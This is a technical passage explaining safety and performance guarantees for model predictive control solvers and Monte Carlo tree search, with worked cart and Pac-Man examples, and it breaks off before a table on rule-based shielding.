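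The controller needs a feasible plan to start with, and the method does not guarantee that it can find one quickly. Inside the terminal set, Rawlings and colleagues also require the stored plan to cost no more than F(x). Without this rule, a cart already at the charger could start with the plan 1, −1, 0, which is feasible and costs 3. If the solver failed to improve that plan, the cart would needlessly drive away and come back. With F(x) = 2x², the plan for a cart at the charger must cost 0, so the cart stays where it is, and the plan for a cart 0.1 away may cost at most 0.02.

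### When the cart gets a push

Suppose something pushes the cart by +2 during the first move from 2.5, so it lands at 3.5 instead of 1.5. Three moves at full strength would then take it only to 0.5, and the shifted plan would take it only to 2. A permitted plan has to end at 0, so none exists and, in the words of Rawlings and colleagues, "the controller fails".

The cart could still reach the charger in four moves, but the planning problem has no feasible solution. One remedy is to replace the requirement that the controller can't meet with a penalty for missing it until a feasible plan exists again. The controller can then produce an action, but the original proof doesn't apply in the meantime. A larger terminal set also helps, but only if the push is small enough. If plans may end within 1 of the charger, the cart has a plan from 3.5, but a push of +3 would have taken it to 4.5 and left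 it without one.

Small pushes do much less harm. From anywhere within 3 of the charger, the original controller's next move brings the cart within 2. A push of up to 1 therefore leaves the cart within 3 of the charger, so the controller can always find a plan. If pushes of up to 0.25 keep coming, the cart won't settle exactly at the charger, but it ends up within about 0.4 of it.

Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright prove in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* that stability survives small enough disturbances and measurement errors, even when the solver returns imperfect plans. They need an additional continuity assumption when there are hard limits on the state. "Small enough" is a weak basis for a certificate, because an engineer needs a number to compare with the gusts or sensor errors in the field. Even this much robustness is not guaranteed for every form of MPC, as Grimm and others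 showed in work cited in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016).

### Planning with a safety margin

Robust MPC starts from a stated bound on the disturbances. The direct approach is to find a plan that respects the limits under every possible sequence of disturbances, but Rawlings and colleagues estimate that this can require more than a million constraints in process control. *Tube MPC* needs much less computation. It plans for an imaginary system with no disturbances and uses a simple feedback rule to keep the real system close to the imaginary one.

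Suppose each push on the cart is at most 0.25 in either direction. Let x̄ be the position of an imaginary cart that nobody pushes, and let ū be its planned input. The real cart uses

u = ū − (x − x̄)/2

With this rule, the gap between the carts halves at every step before the new push is added, so it can never exceed 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. Without the correction, pushes in the same direction would add up without limit. The real cart stays within 0.5 of the planned path, inside a band called a tube. The imaginary cart follows its model exactly, so the earlier proofs apply to it. It converges to the charger, and the real cart ends up within 0.5 of the charger.

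The plan has to leave room for the corrections, which can use up to 0.25 of the motor's strength, so planned inputs must stay within 0.75. Three moves of 0.75 cover only 2.25, so a plan can no longer start at the cart's own position of 2.5. If there were a wall at position 3, planned positions would also have to stay below 2.5.

Designers can recover some of this by letting the first plan use the full input at the first step, where no gap has built up, and keep smaller margins later. The limits become 1, 0.875 and 0.8125, which add up to about 2.69, so the cart can start from 2.5 again. Rawlings and colleagues also describe a version in which the controller may choose a better position for the imaginary cart at each step, as long as the real cart stays inside the tube.

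The tube is still more conservative than this cart requires, since the plain controller could already handle pushes of up to 1. But that was easy to check only because the cart's policy fits in one line. The tube also gives a proof for larger systems whose policy nobody can write out. Its exact width is hard to compute in such systems, so engineers use an overestimate, which makes the method more conservative. Rawlings and colleagues work through a system with two state variables, limits of 1 on both of them and on the input, and disturbances of up to 0.1. An estimate built from three steps of disturbances was so large that it left no permitted plans, and they needed at least four steps to get a usable result.

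The motor can correct only 1 per step, so repeated pushes of +2 would make the cart drift away whatever the plan or margin. The designer has to either show that such pushes don't occur or fit a stronger motor. The tube proof doesn't apply to a push beyond the stated bound. Where no firm bound exists, engineers may use *stochastic MPC*, which allows the system to break its limits with a small chosen probability. The resulting claim is weaker and depends on having the right probabilities for the disturbances.

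### Limited computation

Suboptimal MPC assumes that the plan it accepts is strictly feasible. Many fast solvers approach the limits gradually, and if they stop early, their plans may slightly exceed them. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) covers solvers whose output may be neither optimal nor feasible, as long as they can estimate both errors. The controller gives the solver tighter limits than the real ones. For example, if the cart's inputs could be wrong by 0.01, the solver would have to keep them within 0.99, and they would still stay within the true limit of 1.

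van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, combine such margins with a second measure. When an operator asks for a distant new target, their governor moves the target there in stages. Each planning problem then resembles the one before it, so the old solution is a good starting point and the solver needs fewer iterations. They prove recursive feasibility and stability for linear models with quadratic costs. The proof requires certain constants of the system and solver to satisfy inequalities, which the designer has to bring about by tuning.

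In *Safe-by-Design*, Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) do most of the computation at the design stage. They compute a smooth function that approximates the cost of the best plan, and a region in which the system can safely remain. These must meet conditions much like those on the terminal cost and terminal set. At run time the controller picks the best input for the next instant that keeps the state in the region, instead of planning several steps ahead. This is a small convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one, and a designer can bound the number of iterations in advance. Olucak and colleagues prove that the problem always has a solution when the state is inside the region, and that the state converges to the target.

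In simulations of a spacecraft making large turns under constraints that protect instruments such as telescopes, the method took much less computation than established methods and performed about as well. The guarantee holds only in the precomputed region, and finding a good region is itself a difficult optimisation problem. The theorem also assumes that the controller updates continuously, whereas a real computer updates at intervals.

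### Uncertain and learned models

The shifted plan can also work when engineers don't know the model exactly. Suppose an input of 1 moves the cart by somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The controller can look for a plan that works for every value in that range, and use measurements from each step to narrow the range. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that such a controller is recursively feasible if the range never grows. A plan that works for all values between 0.8 and 1.2 also works for all values between 0.9 and 1.1, so the shifted plan remains feasible after the update. It might fail if new data extended the range down to 0.7. The true value must also lie within the range from the start, and narrowing the range can't establish that it does.

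Statistical learning doesn't usually provide a range that is certain to contain the true parameters. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, maintain a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and update it as data arrive. At each step the controller plans for the worst case within a credible interval, a range that contains the parameters with a chosen probability under the current distribution. It averages over random noise separately. They give conditions under which the distribution concentrates on the true values and prove that the controller regains stability as this happens. The result extends to a version that needs less computation, which starts from the previous step's control policy and improves it.

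However, Li and colleagues assume recursive feasibility, so somebody would still have to prove that the controller in a particular system can always find a plan that satisfies its constraints. Their stability guarantee is also asymptotic, so it gives the least assurance early in operation, when the controller has little data and its model is most likely to be wrong.

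## Can the solver be shown to give a right answer in time?

The proofs about MPC assume that the controller has a permitted plan when the next input is due. If the solver for the car near the wall finishes one time step late, the car no longer has room to stop. A solver with a programming error might return on time with a plan that drives the car into the wall. A controller that keeps a shifted plan in reserve can tolerate a slow solver, but it still needs a first plan. Engineers therefore want to know how long the solver can take in the worst case, and whether its code correctly implements the mathematics.

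Most results of this kind concern linear MPC, where the model and limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, so each planning problem is a *quadratic program*. When the program is convex, as it usually is, a short set of equations and inequalities shows whether a given plan is the best.

### Solving every problem in advance

*Explicit MPC* removes the solver from the device. Engineers solve the planning problem for all states beforehand and store the answer as an explicit policy. They can do this for infinitely many states because the best plan follows a single linear formula wherever the same limits are *active*, meaning that the plan meets them exactly. For the cart that must end its three-move plan at the charger, the formulas are:

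| Distance x from the charger | Moves at full strength | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.6 | none | −5x/8, −x/4, −x/8 |
| 1.6 to 2.5 | the first | −1, −2(x − 1)/3, −(x − 1)/3 |
| 2.5 to 3 | the first two | −1, −1, −(x − 2) |

With the mirror images on the other side of the charger, this gives five regions. The cart carries out only the first move, so the device can merge regions where that move is the same and store only three. At run time it finds the region that contains the cart's position and evaluates that region's formula.

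Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023), in *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, note that the worst-case time of such a lookup is trivial to work out, but that the number of regions restricts the method to small problems. Each planned move can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 27 combinations for the cart, of which only five occur. Ten moves give 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Most may never occur, but the device must store boundaries and a formula for each one that does. If a controller measured eight quantities and had 59,049 regions, the formulas for the first move alone would fill about 2 megabytes at four bytes per number. The microcontroller that Arnström and colleagues used has 512 kilobytes of flash memory.

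### Training a network to imitate the controller

Engineers can also train a neural network on pairs of states and MPC moves, much as researchers compressed the ACAS Xu tables. A simple network does the same arithmetic for every state, so its running time is easy to predict, and it can be far smaller than the table. However, the proofs apply to the MPC controller, which the network only approximates.

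For the cart, a network with two units could reproduce the policy exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, 5x/8 + 1) + max(0, 5x/8 − 1)

Training seldom produces an exact match. Suppose the trained network moves the cart by −x/2 when it is within 2 of the charger and at full strength when it is further away. Both rules consist of straight pieces, so the gap between them must be largest where one of them bends or at the edge of the range. At 1.6, the original moves the cart by −1 and the network moves it by −0.8, a gap of 0.2. They agree at 2 and at 3.

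The network's error therefore acts on the cart like a push of at most 0.2. The original controller can handle pushes of up to 1, so the cart stays within 3 of the charger, and the same calculation as before shows that it ends up within 0.32. The 0.32 bound is pessimistic, because the network halves the distance at every step once the cart is within 2, so the cart converges to the charger. The proof gives a looser result because it allows the error to be any push of up to 0.2, although the error shrinks as the cart gets closer.

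For larger networks of the same type, a solver like the one in *Reluplex* can search for the largest gap, but the search may become too slow as the network grows. Testing on random states takes less computation, but even if every test passes, the error may still exceed the bound in rare states that the cart could reach.

A third option is to let the network propose a whole plan and apply the acceptance test from suboptimal MPC to it. The stability guarantee then doesn't depend on how well the network was trained.

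### Counting the solver's steps

When the table would be too large and the engineers don't want an approximation, the device has to run a solver. *Active-set solvers*, a popular choice, guess which limits are active, solve the resulting linear equations, and correct the guess until the plan passes the test for optimality.

For example, suppose the cart is at 2.8 and the solver starts by assuming that no limit is active. The equations give a first move of −1.75, which exceeds the limit, so the solver fixes that move at −1. The second solution is −1, −1.2, −0.6, so the solver fixes the second move at −1 as well. The third solution is −1, −1, −0.8, which is the best permitted plan. When the cart is at 2, the solver needs two iterations, and when the cart is at 1, it needs one.

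An engineer can find the worst case without trying every position. In the first iteration the first move is −5x/8, which is within its limit up to x = 1.6. In the second iteration the second move is −2(x − 1)/3, which is within its limit up to x = 2.5. The worst case is three iterations, which positions beyond 2.5 need.

Arnström and Axehill (2020), in *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, automate this reasoning:

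1. Start with one region that contains every state and target the controller may meet.
2. Carry out one iteration of the solver with the state left as an unknown, so that its results are formulas.
3. Split the region according to what the solver would do next: add a particular limit, drop one, or stop.
4. Discard the empty pieces, and repeat the process on every piece where the solver has not stopped.
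5. Read off the largest number of iterations.

In theory, the number of iterations an active-set solver needs may grow exponentially with the number of planned inputs. This method finds the actual worst case for a particular controller. For a model of an F-16 aircraft with ten unknown quantities, it produced 41,971 regions in about nine minutes and found a worst case of 21 iterations. Arnström and Axehill confirmed that 21 was not an overestimate by running the solver on a point from the worst region. Random sampling for the same length of time never found a problem that took more than 14 iterations, so a designer who relied on it would have allowed time for a third fewer iterations than the worst case requires.

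Some versions of the solver produce regions with curved boundaries, which are harder to check for emptiness. Arnström and Axehill can replace these with straight boundaries that enclose slightly more than the original regions. In a small artificial example, this raised the bound on iterations from 4 to 6. For the F-16, the bound stayed at 21, and the analysis took 541 seconds instead of 4,689.

### Rounding errors

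These counts assume exact arithmetic, but small processors often work at low precision. A rounding error can make a solver wrongly flag a plan as breaking a limit, and the solver may then cycle through the same guesses forever.

In *Lift, Partition, and Project*, Arnström and Axehill (2022) treat the error as another unknown. At each iteration they split the combined region of states and errors, then project the pieces back onto the states. The pieces can overlap because the solver may take different steps for the same state, depending on the error.

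The test case was a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart. With exact arithmetic, the solver needed at most 8 iterations to bring every violation of a limit below one millionth. With rounding errors of up to 0.0001, the worst case reached the cap of 15 iterations without meeting that tolerance. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the worst case to 9 iterations. A designer can use such results to choose a tolerance before the controller runs, but still has to supply a correct bound on the rounding errors, which requires a separate analysis of the solver.

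### From iterations to milliseconds

The time an iteration takes depends on the code, the compiler and the processor. To convert iteration counts into an exact worst-case execution time, Arnström and colleagues run one problem from each region on the real device. Within a region, the solver makes the same guesses in the same order. If the code is written suitably, the processor then executes the same instructions and reads the same memory addresses for every state, so every state takes the same time.

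Ordinary code may not meet this condition. A routine that finds the smallest number in a list usually stores a new value only when it finds a smaller one, so its running time depends on the order of the list. Arnström and colleagues rewrote the routine so that it does the same arithmetic for every entry.

Their main experiment also used a pendulum on a cart, with a horizon of 10 steps. The analysis took 14 seconds and found 89,149 regions. The microcontroller took a total of 627 seconds to solve one problem from each region. The slowest problem took 136,809 processor cycles, or about 1.6 milliseconds at 84 megahertz. To check the theory, they ran a million randomly chosen problems, and each took the number of cycles measured for its region.

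By comparison, the commercial tool aiT derives a time limit from the program and a model of the processor. It took 215 seconds and gave a bound of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times the true maximum. A designer who relied on that bound might buy a much faster processor than the controller needs. However, aiT works on programs in general, whereas the exact method works only for certain active-set solvers.

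Arnström and colleagues can also skip some of the runs. If the solver's guesses in one region are just the beginning of a longer sequence in another, the first region can't be the slowest. The table shows how the work grows with the horizon when they use this shortcut:

| Horizon | Regions | Problems run | Time on the device | Worst case (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,003 | 900 | 6 seconds | 48,543 |
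| 10 | 89,149 | 52,637 | about 6 minutes | 136,809 |
| 14 | 1,543,888 | 1,020,459 | about 2.5 hours | 322,566 |

As in explicit MPC, the number of regions grows quickly. But engineers need these regions only during the analysis, so the finished device doesn't have to store them.

### Solvers with a fixed number of iterations

Almost every solver lets its user limit running time by setting a maximum number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this "cheating" because a solver that stops at the maximum may return a poor answer. They require a solver, by the deadline, either to reach a stated accuracy or to report that no permitted plan exists.

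Their solver, EIQP, is an *interior-point method*. It approaches the best plan through the inside of the permitted set instead of guessing which limits are active. Let n be the number of variables plus the number of constraints, and ε the required accuracy. EIQP rescales every problem so that two measures of error start at no more than n + 1. One measures how far the current values are from satisfying the problem's equations, and the other how far they are from the best solution. Each iteration multiplies both by exactly

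1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)

The number of iterations that brings them down to ε is therefore

N = ⌈ log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)) ⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and ε = one millionth, each iteration removes about 4.1% of the remaining error, and N = ⌈18.42/0.0423⌉ = 436. For n = 399, about four times the size, N is 947. The numbers in the problem don't matter, so the count holds even if the model changes from one step to the next. The drawback is that an easy problem takes as many iterations as a hard one.

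Wu and colleagues tried EIQP on an F-16 model whose controller must respond every 50 milliseconds. On a desktop computer, EIQP took 8.7 milliseconds with a horizon of 10 steps, 47.6 with 20, and 86.3 with 25. With horizons of 15 or more steps, the aircraft slightly exceeded its limits, although ε was only 10⁻⁸. Longer horizons made the equations more sensitive to small errors, so solving the rescaled problem accurately did not ensure that the aircraft stayed within its real limits. Wu and colleagues chose a horizon of 10.

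The proof fixes the amount of arithmetic, but these times were measured. In a cruise-control example, EIQP took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the same work did not always take the same time. Guaranteeing a strict deadline would also require control over the processor.

In a test on randomly generated problems, EIQP also detected every one that had no solution. MATLAB's standard solver missed many of these, and the popular solver OSQP missed some even with a cap of 500,000 iterations. A controller needs to detect such problems early enough to switch to a backup.

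### Proving the code correct

A theorem about an algorithm doesn't rule out a mistake in the program that implements it. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, can help to rule out such mistakes. Programmers write comments that state what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards. Frama-C turns these into logical statements, which an automatic prover tries to prove.

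Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, did this for the *ellipsoid method*. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all permitted plans. At each iteration it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, discards a half that can't contain the best plan, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. For n unknowns, the volume shrinks each time by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(n + 1))). The number of iterations needed is

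N = 2n(n + 1) log(RV/(rε))

Here R is the radius of a ball that contains the permitted set, r is the radius of a ball that fits inside it, and V is at least the difference between the highest and lowest costs in the set. With ten unknowns, R/r = 100 and V/ε = 1,000, the method needs 2,533 iterations. Cohen and colleagues show how to choose R, r and V so that the same iteration count holds for every state within a given distance of the origin.

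Cohen and colleagues used Frama-C to prove that the solver's code returns a permitted plan whose objective value is within ε of the best. They chose the ellipsoid method, although it is slow, because its numerical errors are easier to control than those of interior-point methods. They analyzed rounding errors separately. If the method kept cutting in the same direction, the ellipsoid would become extremely thin and the program's numbers would grow exponentially. They added a correcting step that prevents this, so they can bound the numbers before the program runs.

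*Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Davy, Feron and colleagues, 2018) verifies the code of an interior-point method for problems with linear costs. A tool generates C code for one control problem, along with the comments that Frama-C needs to verify it. The proof shows that the code finishes in a known number of iterations and returns a permitted plan close to the best one. For problems with three variables and nine constraints, the proof took about two minutes.

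Davy and colleagues treated the program's numbers as exact, so their proof does not cover rounding failures like those Arnström and Axehill found in active-set solvers. They also assumed several facts without a machine-checked proof, including some textbook theorems about optimisation and the correctness of the routine that solves the linear equations. A mistake in one of these could invalidate the result.

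### Why these methods do not cover open-ended search

The exact execution times hold only if the model and limits stay as they were in the analysis. The processor must also start each calculation in a known state, which Arnström and colleagues ensured by clearing the chip's instruction cache. If engineers can't arrange the same state every time, they can test from a state at least as slow as any the device will start from, which gives an upper bound on the execution time. Nothing may interrupt the solver either. If the processor stops to handle a sensor message, the calculation may take longer than the certified maximum.

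Controllers for nonlinear systems often compute a new linear approximation at every step, which changes the equations and invalidates the map of regions. EIQP's iteration count still applies because it depends only on the problem's size, but the solver's answer is accurate for the linear approximation, not necessarily for the original nonlinear problem.

A developer can limit the time that tree search or a reasoning model takes by capping visits or tokens, but like a cap on a solver's iterations, this doesn't show that the answer is good. Arnström and Axehill can trace their solvers because each decision depends on simple inequalities in the state. Those solvers also stop only when the plan passes a test showing that it is the best one. Tree search has far too many possible sequences of visits to trace in this way, and reaching the visit limit doesn't generally show that the most visited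 move is best. A reasoning model may produce the token that ends its reasoning after a wrong answer.

Some forms of search can have a fixed amount of computation and a proven error bound. The planner of Kearns, Mansour and Ng has both, but it needs far too much computation to be usable.

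## What guarantees does Monte Carlo tree search carry?

Monte Carlo tree search can need far less computation than the planner of Kearns, Mansour and Ng because it mostly visits the moves that look best so far. Its main guarantee is that it would find the best move if it could run forever. Much less is known about a search that stops after a fixed number of visits, and on some trees the search provably needs more visits than any computer could carry out. Engineers have therefore tried to add guarantees from outside the search, mostly by ruling out certain moves before it considers them.

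### How the search divides its visits

The four steps of each visit are to follow the tree to its edge, add a position, estimate its value (for instance by random play) and update the averages along the path. The most common rule for choosing moves in the first step is *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). It picks the move with the highest score

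Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has hardly tried.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is √2. One move has an average of 0.6 after 90 visits, so it scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92. The other has an average of 0.4 after 10 visits and scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.4, the search visits it 25 times in a row before returning to the first move. The search always returns to a neglected move eventually, because ln N keeps growing.

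AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network in two of the steps. The network estimates the value of a new position, which replaces the random play, and it gives each move a probability P. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write the selection score as

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

With c = 2, the same two moves score 0.71 and 1.31 if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and the search again tries the second. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they score 0.80 and 0.58, and the search stays with the first.

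A good network greatly reduces the amount of searching needed, but if it gives a good move too low a probability, the search may not try that move for a long time. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, and the program values untried moves at 0. If the alternative keeps averaging 0.6, the search won't try the move until it has made about 90,000 visits.

### What the convergence theorem leaves out

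Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem assumes that the problem has a fixed number of moves D and rewards between 0 and 1, and that the search multiplies its exploration bonuses by D. As the number of visits n grows, the expected error in the value of the starting position shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log n)/n, and the probability that the move with the highest average is not the best one goes to zero.

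The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At the last move, each option's reward comes from a fixed distribution, as with a slot machine, and the behaviour of the selection rule is well understood. One level up, the rewards drift because the search below is still learning which moves are good. Kocsis and Szepesvári argue that the average rewards converge quickly enough for the same reasoning to apply at each level.

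The theorem is of little use for choosing a visit limit. Its bound on the probability of a wrong move is proportional to

(1/n)^(ρ/2 · (Δ/36)²)

where Δ is the gap between the best move and the next best, and ρ is a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If ρ is 1 and the gap is 0.1, halving the bound takes about 10^78,000 times as many visits. The real error may fall much faster, but the theorem doesn't show it.

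Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the proof also has a gap, since it treats certain random quantities as independent when they are not. They doubt that the missing step can be proved with a logarithmic bonus, because large deviations from the average are more common than the proof allows. They repair the result with a bonus that grows as N^(1/4)/√n. Leaving constants aside, this is close to the UCT bonus at 100 visits and about six times larger at a million. AlphaZero's bonus also grows as a power of N, but a different one, so the repaired theorem supports its general form without covering it exactly.

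With the repaired rule, the error in the value of the starting position is at most

δε₀ + (a constant)/√n

where ε₀ is the largest error in the value estimates at the bottom of the tree, and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the tree's depth. More visits shrink only the second term. If δ is 0.5 and a network's estimates can be wrong by 0.2, the bound never falls below 0.1. Errors of this kind matter in practice, and opponents have beaten the strong Go program KataGo by steering it into positions that its network misjudged.

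The repaired theorem applies when each move has a single possible result. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended it in 2025 to moves with random results. The 2026 paper proves convergence for a search that gives bad outcomes extra weight instead of maximising the average. Ordinary MCTS ranks a certain reward of 0.5 equal to an even chance of 0 or 1, whereas a cautious search would rank the certain reward higher.

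Guarantees for a search that stops exist in a simpler setting. Shah and colleagues describe work by Teraoka and others and by Kaufmann and Koolen that bounds the number of samples needed to evaluate a game or choose a good first move to a chosen accuracy and confidence. But these methods start with the complete game tree and draw independent samples at its leaves, whereas MCTS is mostly used where the tree is too large to write down.

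### A tree that misleads the search

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree on which UCT does extremely badly. The tree is like a road with, for example, 20 junctions, where the agent can leave or drive on at each one. Leaving at the first junction earns 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Driving on at all 20 earns 1.

The best policy is to stay on the road, but the search finds the 0.95 exit at once, and everything it finds further along at first is worse. To reach the end, it has to pick "drive on" at every junction during a single visit, even though the exit at each junction has a better average than anything it has found beyond. It picks "drive on" over an exit only when that exit has had so many visits that its bonus has become tiny.

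These requirements compound along the road. For AlphaZero's rule with equal probabilities for both moves and c · P = 2, Orseau and Munos show that if the search has passed one junction m times, it has passed the previous one at least (m/40)² times. So 4 million visits to one junction imply at least 10 billion to the one before it, and more than 10^16 to the one before that. They put the total for the whole road at over 10^200 visits. The tree has only about a million endings, so a program that tried them all would finish quickly.

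Plain UCT does even worse on this tree because its exploration bonus grows more slowly. Coquelin and Munos had already derived bounds of this kind, but their proof had an oversight for rewards between 0 and 1, which Orseau and Munos corrected. These results don't contradict the convergence theorem, because the search eventually reaches the end of the path.

Some searches would get around this construction. One that never revisits an ending would soon use up the exits, so Orseau and Munos also consider an endless tree, where this doesn't work. A network that strongly favoured driving on would also lead the search down the road quickly. An auditor would then need evidence that the network is right in the positions that matter.

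Coquelin and Munos trace the failure to bonuses that are too small. Q plus the bonus is meant to be an upper limit on a move's true value, but with UCT the true value can exceed it. They propose a larger bonus that makes the sum an upper limit with high probability. At a position with ten moves still to go, this bonus is about 11,500 times the ordinary statistical margin. It prevents the worst failures, but the search then tries all moves near the start almost equally for a very long time, even if every reward is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other.

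Most real problems are easier than the worst case. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with two moves per position. The number of simulations it needed roughly doubled with every two extra levels of depth, while the number of endings quadrupled. They also shrank the bonus with depth in these tests, so the version they tested differed slightly from the one in their theorem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that worst-case results do not explain why UCT succeeds in games such as Go with a limited number of simulations. Good results on one kind of tree are therefore evidence about similar trees, and a developer would have to argue that the agent's real problems resemble the trees tested.

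### Sparse sampling and the cost of a stronger guarantee

The road example doesn't cause the same problem for sparse sampling, the method of Kearns and colleagues, because it tries every action equally often at every level. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states, but the number of operations per decision grows exponentially with the horizon, reaching 10^870 in the earlier example. Kearns and colleagues found that taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes rewards count for less, cuts the running time to its square root and adds little error, but that would still leave about 10^435 operations.

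Adaptive multistage sampling divides its samples among actions using a bonus like UCT's, but finishes the search below each action before moving on. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) gives the method's running time as proportional to (kN)^H, for k actions, N samples and a horizon of H, with an error that shrinks as H ln N/N. With two actions, 100 samples and a horizon of ten, the method needs about 10^23 operations for an error of 0.46 times some constant.

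Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner that learns only from a simulator can avoid this growth on every problem. They use a tree with two moves per position, where one randomly chosen ending has a reward and everything else is zero. The simulator's outputs give no information about where the reward is until the planner reaches it, so finding it in a tree 30 moves deep takes on the order of a billion simulator calls. MCTS is subject to the same limit, so a useful guarantee for it requires further assumptions about the problem.

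### The best move according to the simulator

All these theorems compare the chosen move with the best one in the planner's own simulator, under the reward its designer wrote. If somebody puts a box on the robot's track and nobody updates the simulator, a search with unlimited visits will still send the robot into the box.

The reward can cause similar trouble. Mazzi and colleagues tested a planner on a simulated robot that has to travel along a cluttered path. On a stretch of length 1.4, the robot earns 1.4 at low speed and 4.2 at top speed, and it loses 100 for a collision. If we ignore later effects, top speed has the higher expected reward when it raises the chance of a collision by less than 2.8 percentage points. If the designer had set the penalty at 10, the limit would be 28 points. The search could converge perfectly with either penalty, but with the smaller one it would often choose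 a speed that most people would consider reckless.

### Ruling out moves with a logical formula

Designers can state some requirements separately from the reward. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) restricts the search with a logical formula about possible futures, called *symbolic advice*. In the paper's example, the game Pac-Man, the player eats food pills in a maze and loses on touching a ghost. The formula requires that Pac-Man never touch a ghost within the planning horizon.

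The formula serves as two kinds of advice. *Selection advice* removes moves from the tree, so the search can't choose them. *Simulation advice* affects only the random play used to estimate a new position's value, by drawing futures in which Pac-Man survives.

The convergence theorem still holds if the selection advice meets two conditions. The player must be able to follow the advice whatever the ghosts do, and the advice must leave at least one optimal strategy available. The tree pruned by the advice then has the same optimal value as the full tree, and any optimal move in it is also optimal in the full tree. If the penalty for losing is large enough, a strategy that risks contact with a ghost is never optimal when a safe one exists, so pruning the risky moves removes no optimal strategy. Simulation advice needs neither condition, because convergence doesn't depend on how the first estimates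 are made.

The proof that pruning preserves the best move is sound in itself, but Busatto-Gaston and colleagues rely for convergence on the 2006 results that Shah and colleagues found to be incomplete.

To find the allowed moves, a solver checks statements of the form "after this move, for every reply by the ghosts, there is a move such that, for every reply...". These become expensive as they get longer, so the experiments checked only three steps ahead. When no move was safe for three steps, the program dropped the selection advice and considered every move. The search itself looked ten steps ahead and made 100 visits per decision. The table shows the percentage of 100 games won on a small maze:

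| Player | Four random ghosts | One chasing ghost, three random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 17 | 11 |
| Selection advice only | 25 | 16 |
| Simulation advice only | 71 | 27 |
| Both | 85 | 33 |
| Humans | 44 | 24 |

Most of the improvement came from the simulation advice, which gives the search better estimates but does not forbid any actions. With both kinds of advice, each decision took about three times as long. Plain MCTS with the same extra time won only 26% of games against random ghosts.

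Even the best version lost 15% of those games, because a position that is safe for three steps may be a trap on the fourth. The car that planned two steps ahead and ran out of room to brake had the same problem. In a maze with one ghost and no dead ends, Pac-Man always has a safe move, so checking one step ahead is enough to stay safe forever. Several ghosts can close in from both sides, and then there may be no strategy that guarantees safety.

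### Fitting rules to recorded decisions

Mazzi and colleagues studied POMCP, a form of MCTS for agents that can't fully observe their situation. POMCP represents how likely each possible state is with a set of states, called a *belief*, and starts each simulation from a state drawn from that set. It plans only for the beliefs it reaches, so it never writes out its full policy.

One test is a standard problem called Tiger. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. An expert writes a *rule template* with blanks, such as "open a door when the probability of treasure behind it is at least x", and may add firm requirements, in this case that x exceed 0.9. A logic solver then fills in the blanks so that the rule agrees with as many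 recorded decisions as possible.

For one set of runs, the solver found that the agent listened when neither door's probability exceeded 0.847 and opened a door when one was at least 0.966. These numbers make sense because one sound puts the probability at about 85%, where opening a door would lose 6.5 on average. Two sounds that agree raise it to about 97%, where opening gains about 6.7. The agent had no beliefs between the two thresholds, so the data don't show what it would do there.

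The fitted rules also help to find mistakes. Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave POMCP too low a value for the range of possible rewards. This made the exploration bonus too small, so the search sometimes settled on a move too early. They then flagged decisions whose beliefs were far from any that satisfied the rule. On faulty Tiger runs with the range set to 40 instead of 110, this method had an F1 score of 0.98 (1 means no missed errors and no false alarms), compared with 0.44 for a standard anomaly detector.

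For the robot on the cluttered path, 33 of 3,500 decisions did not match the fitted rule for top speed. Most were close to the boundary, but the method flagged four. In one, the robot chose top speed although it considered the path about equally likely to be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed.

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, then used such rules as a shield. Before each search, the shield removes the actions that the rules forbid for the current belief, and POMCP chooses among the rest. If none are left, the agent takes a default safe action, such as listening. The first row for each task in the table has the correct reward range:

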